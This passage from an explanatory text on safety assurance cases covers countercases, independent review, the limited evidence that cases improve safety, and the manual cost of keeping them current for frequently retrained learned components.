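Supporters of assurance cases reply that the search for harm can be part of the case. Under Assurance 2.0, for example, engineers are asked to look for defeaters and sometimes to build a countercase. A psychology experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) offers some support for this approach. Students judged studies about the death penalty, and telling them to be fair did little to reduce their bias. Asking them to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite reduced it much more. Judging a study on a political question is very different from assessing an aircraft,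 but the result suggests that giving people the specific task of arguing the other side may work better than telling them to be objective.

The other common reply is independent review, but the Nimrod case shows that appointing a reviewer is not enough. Reviewers need the time and expertise to read the evidence, access to the hazard log, and the power to delay approval. They should also record the doubts they raised and what happened to each one. The four example requirements for the runway-alignment system contain so many gaps that a review raising no doubts would be suspicious.

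Leveson's criticism applies most strongly to cases written after the design is finished. Tim Kelly, who did much to develop Goal Structuring Notation, warned in 2008 about "apologetic" safety cases, which defend a design that engineers should have changed. When engineers start with the hazards and keep revising the design until the risk is acceptable, they are doing much of what Leveson recommends. A rough test of a case is whether it led to any design changes. If it led to none, its writers probably didn't look hard enough for problems, since a first design is rarely good enough to need no changes.

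### What studies show

Very few controlled studies have tested whether assurance cases make systems safer. Leveson observed in 2011 that most papers on the subject gave opinions or advice on preparing a case, not evidence that cases work. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill's review for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), drew on more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. It identified seven main benefits claimed for assurance cases and presented evidence for and against them. Practitioners can explain in interviews how a case might help, for instance by making a team write down its assumptions, but interviews can't establish whether the team would have found the same problems without a case.

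Comparing accident rates directly would take an enormous amount of data. Suppose that assurance cases halved the rate of runway excursions from one per million taxis to one per two million. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need nearly 50 million taxis in each of two groups, one with assurance cases and one without. They would also have to ensure that the better-funded or more careful companies did not all end up in the same group.

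Comparing an industry before and after it adopts safety cases is easier, but other things usually change at the same time. After the Piper Alpha fire, for example, the UK introduced safety cases for offshore installations and also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator. Either change, or better equipment, could explain a fall in accidents.

Conventional airliner software has an excellent safety record under DO-178C, which lists objectives but does not require an explicit assurance case, so a written argument is not essential for safety. But the industry had decades of experience with conventional software to suggest that those objectives were enough, and it has little such experience with learned components. Writing down the reasons for trusting a process is therefore more important for learned components, although nobody has measured how much it helps.

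A smaller experiment would be practical. Researchers could give engineers the same description of a system with known gaps, such as the missing requirement for sideways position in the runway-alignment example. Half the engineers would get an ordinary set of documents and the other half a linked policy and argument. The researchers would then record how many gaps each group found, how long it took and how many false concerns it raised. This would test whether the linked format helps engineers find gaps, which is one of the main ways assurance cases are supposed to prevent accidents, but it would not show that they do prevent accidents.

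### The cost of keeping a case up to date

The cost of the approach is clearer than its benefit. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research by Cârlan and others which found that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and prone to error. It also found that methods for identifying which parts of a case a change affects tend to flag too many, so engineers recheck parts that are still sound.

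Practitioners describe similar problems. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara et al., 2016) is based on 97 valid responses. Respondents most often worked out the effects of a change entirely by hand, and their most commonly reported difficulty was inadequate software tools.

Learned components make this worse because developers retrain them often. In a hypothetical case, each new version of a network affects 10 claims in its safety case, but the analysis flags 80, and each takes four hours to check. The team spends 320 hours on every update instead of 40. With monthly updates, that is 3,840 hours a year, or the work of at least two full-time engineers. A team under pressure might start approving flagged claims without reading them, and the safety case would then look up to date when it wasn't.

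Abeywickrama and colleagues' framework includes software, not yet built, that would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after each change, so that engineers would gather new evidence only for the invalid and uncertain ones. For now, teams can limit the work by retraining less often and releasing several changes together, although batching makes it harder to tell which change caused a new failure. They can also keep the case short, as Haddon-Cave recommended, by leaving out material that supports no claim.
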